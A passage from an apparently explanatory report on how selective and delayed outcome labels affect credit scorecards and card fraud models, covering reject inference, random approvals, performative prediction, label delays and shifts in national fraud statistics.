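No other characteristic in the bank's records would have done better, and Bücker proves that this follows from using a scorecard to decide whom to accept. A scorecard built to predict default uses the facts that help predict it, so if the lender follows the scorecard, any fact that played no part in acceptance did not help the scorecard predict default. The proof does not cover facts that predict default in a form the scorecard cannot represent, or lenders that select applicants for some purpose other than avoiding default.

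Reweighting performed poorly on the same data because the bank had accepted 63.4 percent of existing customers but only 6.5 percent of new ones. One accepted borrower represented 307 applicants, and the weighted data were only about as informative as 342 equally weighted cases. Dropping the new customers would have made the weights less extreme, but it would have excluded the people the bank knew least about.

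### Loans approved at random

The direct solution is to lend to some applicants regardless of their scores. Monedo, an online lender, did this with 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the results to test methods of reject inference. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Much of that gap is to be expected, since a working scorecard turns away people who look risky on recorded facts. The random loans let lenders measure how a scorecard performs on the whole range of applicants.

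Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with several methods and tested them on the random loans. The last column below is the average default rate among the borrowers each scorecard would accept if the lender approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treat all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
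| Assign outcomes from bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The standard methods made little difference, and treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter made the results much worse. Bias-aware self-learning, which the researchers developed, did best. It first removes the rejected applicants least like accepted borrowers, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the clearest cases among the rest, and a more flexible model trains on the enlarged data. This lowered the default rate by 1.8 percentage points compared with ignoring rejected applicants. The researchers were testing their own method, and three of the five worked at Monedo at the time, but using the random loans made the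 test much harder to rig than one on accepted loans.

Older evidence was also discouraging. *Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (2010) reports that earlier studies found no appreciable benefit from augmentation, a common reweighting method, in logistic models. Augmentation did not improve ranking, and it made the right cut-off harder to find. Most research on reject inference could not have settled whether it helps, because the test samples did not represent all applicants. Only seven of the 28 earlier studies that Kozodoi and colleagues list had a sample that did.

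Missing outcomes harmed the testing of Monedo's scorecards more than their training. Tests on accepted loans typically missed a scorecard's true AUC by 0.12, far more than the difference between most of the methods in the table. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by including rejected applicants in the test. They drew a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using a probability of default from an existing score, then calculated the AUC and averaged it over many draws.

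This assumes that the existing score is roughly right about rejected applicants, which was plausible at Monedo because it approved loans automatically. At the lender in the worked example, a score trained on the 40 accepted borrowers would give the 60 rejected applicants a 5 percent chance of default, and the test would repeat the mistake. In simulations where unrecorded facts influenced acceptance, the method became less accurate but still worked better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

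Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training could add up to 2.07 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, and better testing up to 5.67 by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. They calculated these figures from assumed loan terms, based on US averages of $375 at 17.33 percent interest, rather than from Monedo's accounts. The figures are also not quite consistent, because the reported gain from better testing of $29.27 per loan is 7.8 percent of $375, which is above the 5.67-point maximum.

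Random lending also costs money. On the same terms, a lender would lose about $158,000, or $80 per loan, on 1,967 loans with a 66 percent default rate if it recovered half of what defaulters owed. The lender would have made some of these loans anyway, so only part of the loss comes from the experiment.

### Retraining on accepted loans again and again

Selective labels create a feedback loop when a lender retrains its model on the loans that the previous version accepted. Whether the loop corrects an error depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. In the worked example, the model is too optimistic and accepts all 100 applicants, so the lender sees 14 of them default and the next version can predict a 14 percent default rate.

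When a model overestimates a group's default risk, the error can persist. Suppose a lender breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent, and its model predicts 14 percent for a group of applicants, so the lender rejects them all. If the group's true rate later falls to 6 percent, there are no new loans to reveal the improvement. Retraining more often does not help, because each new batch of data leaves out the same people.

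*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an extreme example to prove that retraining can make a model more confident in a mistaken rule. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's first model accepts only one group, 10 percent of applicants. The lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepted, all of whom repaid, so retraining makes the model as confident as its settings allow in the rule that excludes the other 90 percent. The same kind of model trained on everyone's outcomes would have accepted all applicants. The example uses a deliberately restricted model with one adjustable weight, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does.

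Simulations suggest that a lender that learns only from the applicants it accepts suffers a lasting loss, but not one that keeps growing. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its scorecard 500 times, each time adding its newly accepted loans to the training data. The scorecard slowly improved as the data grew, but it never caught up with one also trained on the outcomes of rejected applicants. Over 100 runs, the default rate among the borrowers it accepted averaged about 6 percentage points higher than with the other scorecard. Tests on accepted loans gave almost no sign of this, predicting a default rate of about 1.4 percent when the true rate was about 21 percent.

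The simulated applicants stayed the same, whereas real ones change. Other simulations may also show a different trend. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) reports that accuracy falls slightly when models train under this kind of bias.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) later tested a way out of the loop, in which the lender deliberately approves a small share of the applicants it would normally reject. In experiments on three data sets, approving 2 to 5 percent of these applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the loop was, at what the researchers call near-zero cost. Accuracy was a misleading measure of whether this was worthwhile, because it was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, even though approving some improved the quality of the model's rejections.

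The cost depends on how many loans default and how much the lender makes or loses on each one. If a lender would normally reject 10,000 people like the 60 in the worked example but approves 2 percent of them, it makes 200 loans and should see about 40 defaults. That is enough to estimate the default rate to within about 6 percentage points and to tell 20 percent from 5 percent. But if each repaid loan earns $100 and each default costs $3,000, as in the earlier cut-off example, the lender loses $104,000 on those 200 loans.

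### When the decision itself changes the risk

A lender's decisions can affect borrowers' outcomes as well as which outcomes the lender sees. A borrower with a poor score may pay a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. A lower credit limit can prevent someone from taking on too much debt, but it can also lower their score. If a lender halves a $10,000 limit for a customer who owes $2,000, the customer's use of the limit rises from 20 to 40 percent without any new borrowing. In the Boston Fed data described earlier, a difference of that size went with a score about 18 points lower.

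Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that the model is meant to predict. Each version of a model then has its own data distribution, which is the mix of inputs and outcomes that appears once the lender uses that version. The theory also covers borrowers who adapt to a score, and it could apply to chatbots that companies retrain on their users' ratings.

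Suppose 6 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of default that its model predicts, the lender charges extra interest that raises the actual default rate by half a point. The model first predicts 6 percent, and 9 percent default. The lender retrains it to predict 9 percent and raises interest rates, and 10.5 percent default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 11.25 percent, then 11.6 percent, and settles at 12 percent. If each predicted point instead raised the default rate by 1.2 points, it would go from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8 percent and keep climbing until almost nobody repaid.

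A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, as at 12 percent here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's weights change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, so a high γ keeps the best weights from moving much when the data change. β limits how much a change in the data or the weights can alter the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × β ÷ γ. In the interest-rate example, with squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so this factor is just ε, the number of points of actual default that each predicted point adds. Retraining therefore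 converges when ε is 0.5, but convergence is not guaranteed when ε is 1.2.

A stable model can still produce a bad result. At 12 percent, the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem, but half of the defaults are caused by the extra interest the lender charges because of those predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that the lender could predict default separately for each interest rate. To do that well, the lender would need similar borrowers who pay different rates, and there are few of them when the score sets the rate.

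### Limits of the convergence condition

The condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining may also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their assumptions is dropped, retraining never converges in some cases. In one such case, everyone's outcome is 1 if the model predicts below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The theory also requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum. Logistic regression meets this requirement with a suitable penalty on large weights, but neural networks generally don't.

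The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A recession breaks that assumption because defaults rise whichever model is deployed. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that depend only partly on the model. If at least half of the data does not depend on the model, retraining can tolerate a value of ε twice as large. The original theory also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues deal with selective labels by assuming near-worst-case outcomes for rejected applicants, within a range the lender considers possible. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one, and in their lending simulation it did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

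How strongly defaults respond to a score probably depends on which decision the score controls. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) models a lender that only moves its cut-off. A loan may lower a person's risk of default by providing cash, or raise it by adding debt, but moving the cut-off affects only people whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs. If a loan changes the risk of default by 2 percentage points and 5 percent of applicants lie in that range, the move changes at most one outcome in 1,000. Interest rates can affect every borrower, so changing them could have a much larger effect.

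Interest rates can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which safer borrowers are more likely to leave when rates rise. The next model then trains on the riskier group that remains.

### Real loans, simulated responses

Lending data show the first effect in this section most clearly. Monedo's random loans reveal outcomes that a lender normally never sees. The European bank described earlier also recorded how its staff changed applicants' details to get past a score, which would distort the data for the next model. Neither set of records covers several retrainings of a lender's model, so the evidence for the full feedback loop still comes from theory and simulation.

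The experiments on performative prediction in credit combine data on real borrowers with simulated reactions. Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, the data set behind the scorecard in the first section, and simulated them adjusting three inputs, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. By design, the adjustments left actual defaults unchanged. With repeated retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. When the researchers changed the weights gradually instead of refitting the model each time, it also settled when responses were weak, even though none of the tested response strengths met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) uses the same data set and also simulates borrowers' responses.

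These experiments can test the mathematics, but they cannot show how strongly real borrowers respond, because the researchers chose the strength of the response themselves. Perdomo and colleagues introduce their theory with the effect of interest rates on default, but this too is only an illustration. A lender could measure how borrowers respond by randomly assigning different rates or credit limits to applicants with similar scores and comparing their defaults. Without random assignment, changes in the economy could easily hide the effect. In the mortgage data described earlier, the default rate on purchase loans rose by about 8 percentage points in three years, so a change of a point or two due to pricing would have been very hard to detect.

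## How late and selective labels affect fraud models

A lender never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A card issuer approves most payments, so in principle it could learn the outcome of nearly all of them. But it learns a few outcomes within hours and most only after weeks, and it never learns about some frauds.

### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. When a customer pays, the terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Blocking rules written by investigators then refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. A rule might refuse any online payment through an unsecured website.

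A payment that passes these checks goes through. The system then compares it with the cardholder's earlier purchases, and a model gives it a fraud score. Investigators phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards. If a cardholder did not make the payment, the investigator blocks the card and usually checks its other recent payments. The Fraud Detection Handbook adds that some newer systems skip the investigator and text the cardholder about very risky payments, which produces more labels but can reduce customers' trust in the issuer.

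If the model misses a fraud, the issuer finds out only when the cardholder spots it on a statement and disputes it. After a set period, the issuer assumes that every undisputed payment was genuine, so a fraud that nobody notices enters the training data labeled as genuine.

Suppose an issuer handles 100,000 payments in a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its investigators check 100 alerts and find 40 frauds.

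| Payments | Number | Frauds | When the labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked alerts | 100 | 40 | Same day |
| All others | 99,900 | 160 | Weeks later or never |

Precision, the share of alerts that are fraud, is 40 percent. Recall, the share of all frauds that the alerts catch, is 20 percent. That evening the issuer knows its precision but not its recall, because it does not yet know about the other 160 frauds. If cardholders dispute 140 of them and overlook 20, the issuer will eventually calculate its recall as 40 out of 180, or 22 percent. The next model will then train on 20 frauds labeled as genuine transactions.

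The checked alerts are recent, but they include only payments the model scored as high risk, so they miss any fraud it scored low. Fraud makes up 40 percent of them, 200 times its share of all payments. The late labels cover the whole range of payments but describe fraud as it was weeks ago. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates the two problems. A delay unrelated to the model or the outcome only makes a performance estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decisions, or the outcomes themselves, affect which labels arrive.

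### Two models instead of one

In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues argued that pooling all the labels, the obvious way to retrain, wastes the investigators' work. They assumed 100 checked alerts a day and a seven-day delay for all other labels. A pooled model then trained on 700 checked alerts and 16 days of older payments, at about 160,000 a day, so the older payments far outnumbered the alerts.

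They instead trained one random forest on the checked alerts and another on the late labels, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. A payment rated 0.98 and 0.96 gets 0.97, while one rated 0.98 and 0.40 gets 0.69 and probably stays out of the top 100. With separate models, alert precision was 70 percent on payments from 2013 and 66 percent on payments from 2014, compared with 56 percent in both years with pooling.

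The 2017 paper repeated the test on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. It describes the data as spanning three years, but they cover 432 days in two stretches between September 2013 and May 2015. The results for the longer stretch, from August 2014, were:

| Training labels | Alert precision, by payment | Alert precision, by card | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
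| Checked alerts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every payment in the past week, labelled at once | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Checked alerts and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

Investigators make one call per card, however many suspicious payments it has, so precision by card is closer to what they experience. Separating the labels raised this precision from 25 to 37 compromised cards found in 100 checks.

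The model in the third row had lower precision than the model trained only on checked alerts, even though it used the true label of every payment immediately, which no issuer could do. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a model trained on alerts specialises in telling frauds from genuine payments that look suspicious, and this distinction decides who is in the top 100. Selective labels help here because the next day's alerts resemble the ones investigators have just checked, whereas in lending they are harmful because the lender wants to judge people unlike those it accepted.

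However, it helps only with fraud that already scores high. If the model gives a new kind of fraud low scores, investigators will not see it, and the first labels for it will come from disputes. That is a good reason to keep the second model, even though it is less precise by itself.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for the selection by reweighting, as lenders do with accepted borrowers, giving less weight to payments that were very likely to be checked. But those payments are the most similar to the next day's alerts, and the precision of the model trained on alerts fell from 73 to 68 percent. They used a different kind of random forest for this test, which may explain part of the fall. Reweighting did work when they selected payments at random from those above €500, where selection depended on the recorded amount and not on the risk of fraud.

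Separate models kept their advantage when delays were longer. When late labels took 15 days and the models trained on a longer period, precision by card was 38 percent with separate models and 25 percent with pooling. Even 15 days may be optimistic, since Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work at the card network Mastercard, say in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* that labels often take one to six months.

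### Why a high AUC can mislead

The model trained only on late labels had the same AUC as the best-performing pair, 0.94, but its alert precision was 20 percentage points lower. AUC measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments across all 100,000 payments, but investigators see only the 100 ranked highest.

Two extreme models for the day described above show that the model with the higher AUC can find far fewer frauds among the payments investigators check. Suppose the first model spreads the 200 frauds evenly among the 10,000 payments with the highest scores. A typical fraud then scores higher than about 95 percent of genuine payments, so the AUC is about 0.95. But the top 100 payments contain only two frauds, so investigators waste 98 of their 100 calls. Suppose the second model puts 80 frauds in the top 100 and scatters the other 120 at random among the remaining payments.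 Its AUC is only about 0.70, but 80 of the 100 calls find a fraud.

An issuer that chose by AUC would pick the first model. But precision also depends on how much fraud there is to find, so it can rise because fraud has increased, even if the model is no better. In the 2014–2015 data, precision by card peaked in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

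### Payments that never happen

The payments discussed so far all went through, so companies could later learn whether they were fraudulent. When a system blocks a payment, nobody disputes it, and the company cannot easily tell whether it prevented a theft or lost a legitimate sale. Sellers on the payment platform Stripe face this problem routinely because Stripe blocks high-risk payments by default, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*.

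In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described how blocking payments affected retraining at Stripe. In his example, the company trains a model on payments from 2013 and starts blocking those with a score above 50. A year later, it trains the same kind of model on payments from the same months of 2014. The new model does much worse, first in tests and then in use. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the fraud left in the 2014 data was mostly what it had missed. Manapat said the common suspicion, that thieves had adapted, could not explain such a large drop.

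Retraining on such data can undo what the old model had learned. If the old model blocked nearly every suspicious payment made through an anonymous proxy server, the few that got through would be mostly legitimate, and a new model trained on them could score proxy payments as low-risk.

Stripe's remedy was to let a random sample of high-scoring payments through. Suppose a company that blocks 1,000 payments a day starts letting a random 5 percent of them, or 50, through. Disputes later show that 40 of the 50 were fraudulent. Each of the 50 represents 20 payments, so about 800 of the 1,000 are probably fraudulent, and the company has been turning away about 200 honest customers a day. If disputes also reveal 200 frauds among the payments the model approved, the model identifies about 800 of 1,000 total frauds, a recall of 80 percent. The company can also give each of the 50 payments a weight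 of 20 when it trains the next model.

At $100 per fraud, this costs $4,000 a day. One day's sample gives the share of blocks that were correct to within about 11 percentage points. A month's sample costs $120,000 and narrows the margin to about 2 points. Manapat noted that the seller normally pays when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent purchase, so a payment company that runs this experiment must decide whether to compensate sellers for the losses.

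A company can spend less by letting through more payments with scores just above the cut-off, where it is least sure, and very few with the highest scores. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring payments where the expected loss is small or the model is uncertain. But a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates of precision and recall. At Stripe, these estimates jumped when a single payment with such a weight entered or left the 90-day window. Thieves often try a card several times in a row, so Manapat advised allowing or blocking a whole checkout session at once.

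### Random checks on approved payments

Investigators could learn about missed fraud by checking some low-scoring payments. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims. In their simulations, this selection method could prevent a model from ever finding the right weights. Choosing claims at random, but favoring the more suspicious ones, seemed to solve the problem.

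Purely random checks would be a poor use of investigators' time. If the issuer in the worked example spent 5 of its 100 daily checks on payments picked at random from those without alerts, it would find one extra fraud about every four months, but miss about two frauds a day that the same checks would have found among the alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that may well be genuine.

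Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examined how much even a random check can prove if its result arrives late. Imagine two worlds with identical records up to today. In one, every payment the system has just approved is genuine, and in the other every one is fraudulent. No calculation on the records can tell which world the company is in, so it has to assume some limit on how fast risk can change. Deng adds an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence:

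current error rate ≤ upper estimate from past checks + fastest assumed change per day × average age of the checks in days

A company might tolerate fraud in 1 percent of automatic approvals and assume that the rate can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points a day. If its evidence is 30 days old, the rate could have risen by 0.6 points since then, so the past checks have to show a rate of at most 0.4 percent. If the evidence is 50 days old, the rate could have risen by a full point, and no result would be good enough.

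Checks also use staff time that automation is meant to save. In one of Deng's tests, which simulated checks on a public data set, the system could automate 84.4 percent of decisions if risk did not change. Staff still had to review 24.1 percent of cases, because they handled the remaining 15.6 percent and checked about a tenth of the automated ones.

### Forgetting old fraud

Frequent updates help a model learn new kinds of fraud, but they can also make it worse at detecting old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and neural networks are especially prone to it. It matters for fraud detection because some fraud patterns return, such as those around holidays.

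Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, measured it on more than 50 million online payments from the payments company Worldline, where two of them worked. They trained neural networks on 61 days of payments and tested 13 methods over a later stretch of 70 days, with labels arriving after a week. To measure forgetting, they went back to earlier days and tested the updated model on them again:

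forgetting = (precision just after learning a day's labels − precision on that day after later updates) ÷ precision just after learning them

If a model's top 100 cards for a given day include 25 compromised ones just after it trains on that day's labels, but only 20 after another month of updates, its forgetting for that day is 20 percent.

| Method | Precision in top 100 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
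| Never updated | 20.5% | Does not apply |
| Updated daily, no protection | 23.0% | High |
| Old payments mixed into each update | 23.4% | Low |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 24.2% | Highest |
| Ensemble with frozen layers | 25.4% | Fairly low |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 26.2% | Moderate |

With plain daily updating, the network found only 2.5 more compromised cards per 100 than it did with no updating. The best update method added another 3.2, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as the decision to update.

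The penalty on changing important weights did worst, even though it was designed to prevent forgetting. Lebichot and colleagues tuned every method for precision on new payments, which probably left the penalty too weak to preserve what the model had learned earlier. Mixing in old payments worked better, but European data protection law limits how long a company may keep payment records.

The researchers and Worldline's experts chose the ensemble with frozen layers, which averages ten networks in which only the last layer changes after the initial training. Training on some days' payments worsened the ordinary network's predictions for a long time. In the ensemble, the frozen layers were unaffected and the last layer recovered sooner. The ensemble had slightly lower precision but less forgetting. However, 70 days is too short to show whether a model can still recognise last Christmas's fraud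 the following December, when forgetting would be most costly.

### Recent evidence from payment companies

Sethi and colleagues trained a model on two months of payments from a large card issuer and left it unchanged. Between the first and sixth months of testing, the share of fraud it caught, by value, fell by 55.6 percent, and its false alarms tripled. An issuer whose labels took six months to arrive would have seen almost none of this as it happened. The issuer in the study had also declined about half of all transactions, so the reported fraud rate of 0.42 percent covers only those it approved.

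To get an earlier warning, they trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. It estimated that the share of fraud caught had fallen by 34 percent, but the true fall was much larger. On another data set it overestimated the fall, predicting 51 percent when the true figure was 32 percent. It correctly predicted a decline both times, but its estimates were too inaccurate to replace real labels.

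Regular retraining does not help much when an attack is over before its labels arrive. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with labels delayed by two weeks. In the eighth week, thieves made 206 small fraudulent payments in a coordinated burst. The share caught by a periodically retrained model was only 9 percentage points higher than the share caught by a model that was never updated. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history beat the never-updated model by 38 points, without having seen a labelled example of the attack.

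Two of the three researchers were at Coinbase, and they report detection rates only as differences from the model that was never updated. The replay could not show how thieves would have reacted to being blocked. It also had no outcomes for blocked payments, so Tan and colleagues estimated the risk of releasing them by using completed payments one risk level lower. If fraud rises steeply between those two levels, the estimate will be too low.

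*Mind the Gap* describes how Meta dealt with late labels in its models for predicting which customers will not pay. The true labels take weeks or months to arrive, so Meta trained the models on provisional labels based on signals that appear soon after a transaction. Some of these labels are wrong, but they are available much sooner, and in a test on live customers the change produced a statistically significant increase in revenue. A card issuer might do something similar with cardholders' replies to text messages, provided that enough people answer and few mistake their own purchases for fraud.

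## How fraud moves when defences improve

Fraud models go out of date partly because fraudsters respond to them and to banks' other defences. National fraud statistics show the results over several decades by recording which kinds of fraud shrank and which grew after a new defence arrived.

### Card fraud as a share of spending

People spend far more by card than they used to, so the share of spending lost to fraud is more informative than the total lost. UK card fraud losses were more than 29p per £100 spent in 1991 and 14.5p around 2000 (Levi and Handley, 2002). The main sources for later years are *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019) and *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), both from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. In the table below, remote purchase fraud means using stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

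| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All UK card fraud | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £170m | £328m | £610m | 12.4p |
| 2011 | £36m | £221m | £341m | 5.9p |
| 2018 | £16m | £506m | £671m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £5m | £424m | £595m | 5.7p |

The two reports disagree about 2018. The newer one gives losses of 7.0p per £100 spent, but losses of £671 million on spending of £800 billion come to 8.4p, so the older report is right. The newer one seems to have listed several values under the wrong year, one year too late.

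The fraud rate on French cards also fell, from 0.074 percent in 2015 to a record low of 0.047 percent in 2025, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of OSMP, France's payment security observatory. The amount lost to card fraud rose by 9 percent over that period, from €436 million to €475 million, but card use grew faster. In Australia, the rate fell from 0.073 percent in 2018 to 0.057 percent in 2019, according to AusPayNet's *The data shows a sharp decline in card fraud* (2020).

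A fraud rate that covers every kind of payment is harder to interpret. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, reported jointly with the European Central Bank that fraud stayed at about 0.002 percent of the value of payments in 2024, although losses rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. Bank transfers, including very large business payments, make up most of that value. The Paypers reported that in the first half of 2023, fraud made up 0.031 percent of card payments by value but only 0.001 percent of transfers. If thieves move from cards to transfers and steal the same amount, the card rate falls and the transfer rate barely rises.

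### Chip cards and the growth of online shopping

Thieves make counterfeit cards by copying the data on a real card's magnetic stripe. In the mid-2000s British banks added chips, which are much harder to copy, and asked customers for a PIN instead of a signature. Counterfeit losses still rose from £98.6 million in 2006 to £169.8 million in 2008, according to figures that PYMNTS reprinted. Thieves were using these cards in countries that still relied on the stripe, and MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that fraud abroad had nearly doubled in two years. Counterfeit losses then fell by 79 percent in three years.

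Something similar happened later in Australia. AusPayNet's *Australian payments fraud details and data* (2015) attributes much of a 25 percent fall in counterfeit fraud over six years to chip cards. But in 2015, counterfeit fraud on Australian cards rose 77 percent overseas while it fell 10 percent at home. AusPayNet's *Australian payments fraud details and data 2016* (2016) explains that thieves were rushing to use fake cards at US shops before the shops stopped accepting magnetic stripes.

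British figures only partly support the widespread claim that chips also pushed thieves online. FICO, which sells fraud detection software, made this argument about Europe. Between 2008 and 2011, counterfeit losses fell by £134 million, but remote purchase losses also fell, by £107 million, so losses did not simply shift from one type of fraud to the other. Between 2011 and 2018, remote purchase losses rose by £285 million while counterfeit losses fell by only £20 million, so displaced counterfeiters can explain very little of the rise.

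Growth in online shopping explains much more. Electronic Payments International reported that remote purchase losses rose by 243 percent between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose by 524 percent. If losses had kept pace with online shopping, they would have reached about £600 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. The comparison is rough because the losses include those from phone and mail orders, which were already common in 2001. But losses also grew more slowly than online spending in later years. FICO says that UK online spending nearly quadrupled between 2007 and 2015, while remote purchase losses rose by 37 percent.

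Total card fraud therefore rose for a few years after the change to chips, then fell by 44 percent, and in 2016 passed its old peak. As a share of spending, it never returned to its 2008 level.

Banks may have dealt with counterfeit cards first because they bore the losses. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that this is why the industry spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN but comparatively little on remote purchases, where many merchants bore most of the losses.

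### From stolen details to persuaded customers

The next big defence was strong customer authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. European law was due to make it compulsory for online payments in September 2019. It makes stolen card details much less useful on their own, so thieves now need the customer's help. Some trick customers into revealing a code. Others persuade them to make the payment themselves, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud.

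French figures come close to a one-for-one exchange between old and new fraud:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by manipulating the customer | €269m | €516m |
| All other payment fraud | about €976m | €725m |
| Total | about €1,245m | €1,241m |

OSMP cannot observe manipulation directly, so it adds up fraud on card payments that passed strong authentication and fraud on transfers made through online banking. This measure would have risen somewhat as more card payments became subject to strong authentication, even if no thief had changed methods. But the card part rose by only €37 million, compared with €210 million for transfers. Part of the fall in other fraud is in cheque fraud, and French customers are abandoning cheques anyway. Beau and Lasalle (2026) presented the figures in September 2026 in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, and described fraud rates as under control but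 fraud as moving elsewhere.

In the UK the change was less steady. Authorised losses were £421 million in 2020, peaked at £583 million in 2021, fell to £460 million in 2023 and rose again to £576 million in 2025. Unauthorised losses, including card fraud, fell from £784 million to £703 million between 2020 and 2025. Total losses rose by 6 percent over the five years, much less than inflation.

Strong authentication cannot have started this shift, because UK banks already recorded £354 million of authorised scams in 2018. Nobody can date the start precisely, since UK Finance began collecting the figures only in 2017. Criminals were already tricking people before then. Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* attributes a 14 percent rise in card fraud in 2012 to crude methods such as confidence tricks and watching people type their PINs.

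Thieves have also moved from one kind of authorised scam to another. In one group of scams, the victim means to pay a real business or their own bank, but the thief supplies a different account number. British banks began checking whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account, a defence they were still preparing in 2019. The first group's share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. In the other group, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but the goods never arrive or the investment does not exist. A name check does not help against these scams, and losses from them rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million.

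French banks introduced a similar name check only in October 2025. Payment companies in France reported that the value of diverted transfers rose by 62 percent that year, while in Britain losses to most scams of this kind fell. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the 2026 figures will be a better test.

### Why a scam looks like the customer

A traditional fraud model detects signs that a stranger is using the account. Suppose 60 percent of account thefts involve a device the customer has never used, compared with 2 percent of genuine payments. By Bayes' rule, an unfamiliar device multiplies the odds of fraud by 60 ÷ 2, or 30, while a familiar one multiplies them by 40 ÷ 98, or about 0.4.

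In an authorised scam, customers use their own phone in their usual place and pass the security checks. If the model has three independent clues like these, it cuts its estimated odds of fraud to about a fifteenth. The evidence that helps protect customers from thieves therefore makes the scam look safer than an average payment, which is a form of concept drift.

The bank still has a few clues, such as a new payee or an unusual amount, but they also fit a customer paying a builder for the first time. Some scams avoid even these. UK Finance reports that investment scams often begin with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average. Victims who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Some take years to realise what happened, so the labels for these scams can arrive even later than those for other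 fraud.

OSMP recommends looking for signs that someone is directing the customer. A bank might check whether the customer is on a call while approving an unusual payment, or notice that they have just closed a savings account, added a payee and raised their transfer limit. Branch staff sometimes have better information than any model. In April 2025 two British customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 went back to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in a van.

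### Generated voices, images and documents

Since 2024, banks and consumer groups have warned that thieves use AI to imitate voices, forge documents and write convincing messages. The earlier shifts followed new defences, but this one came from tools that made deception easier and let more people attempt it.

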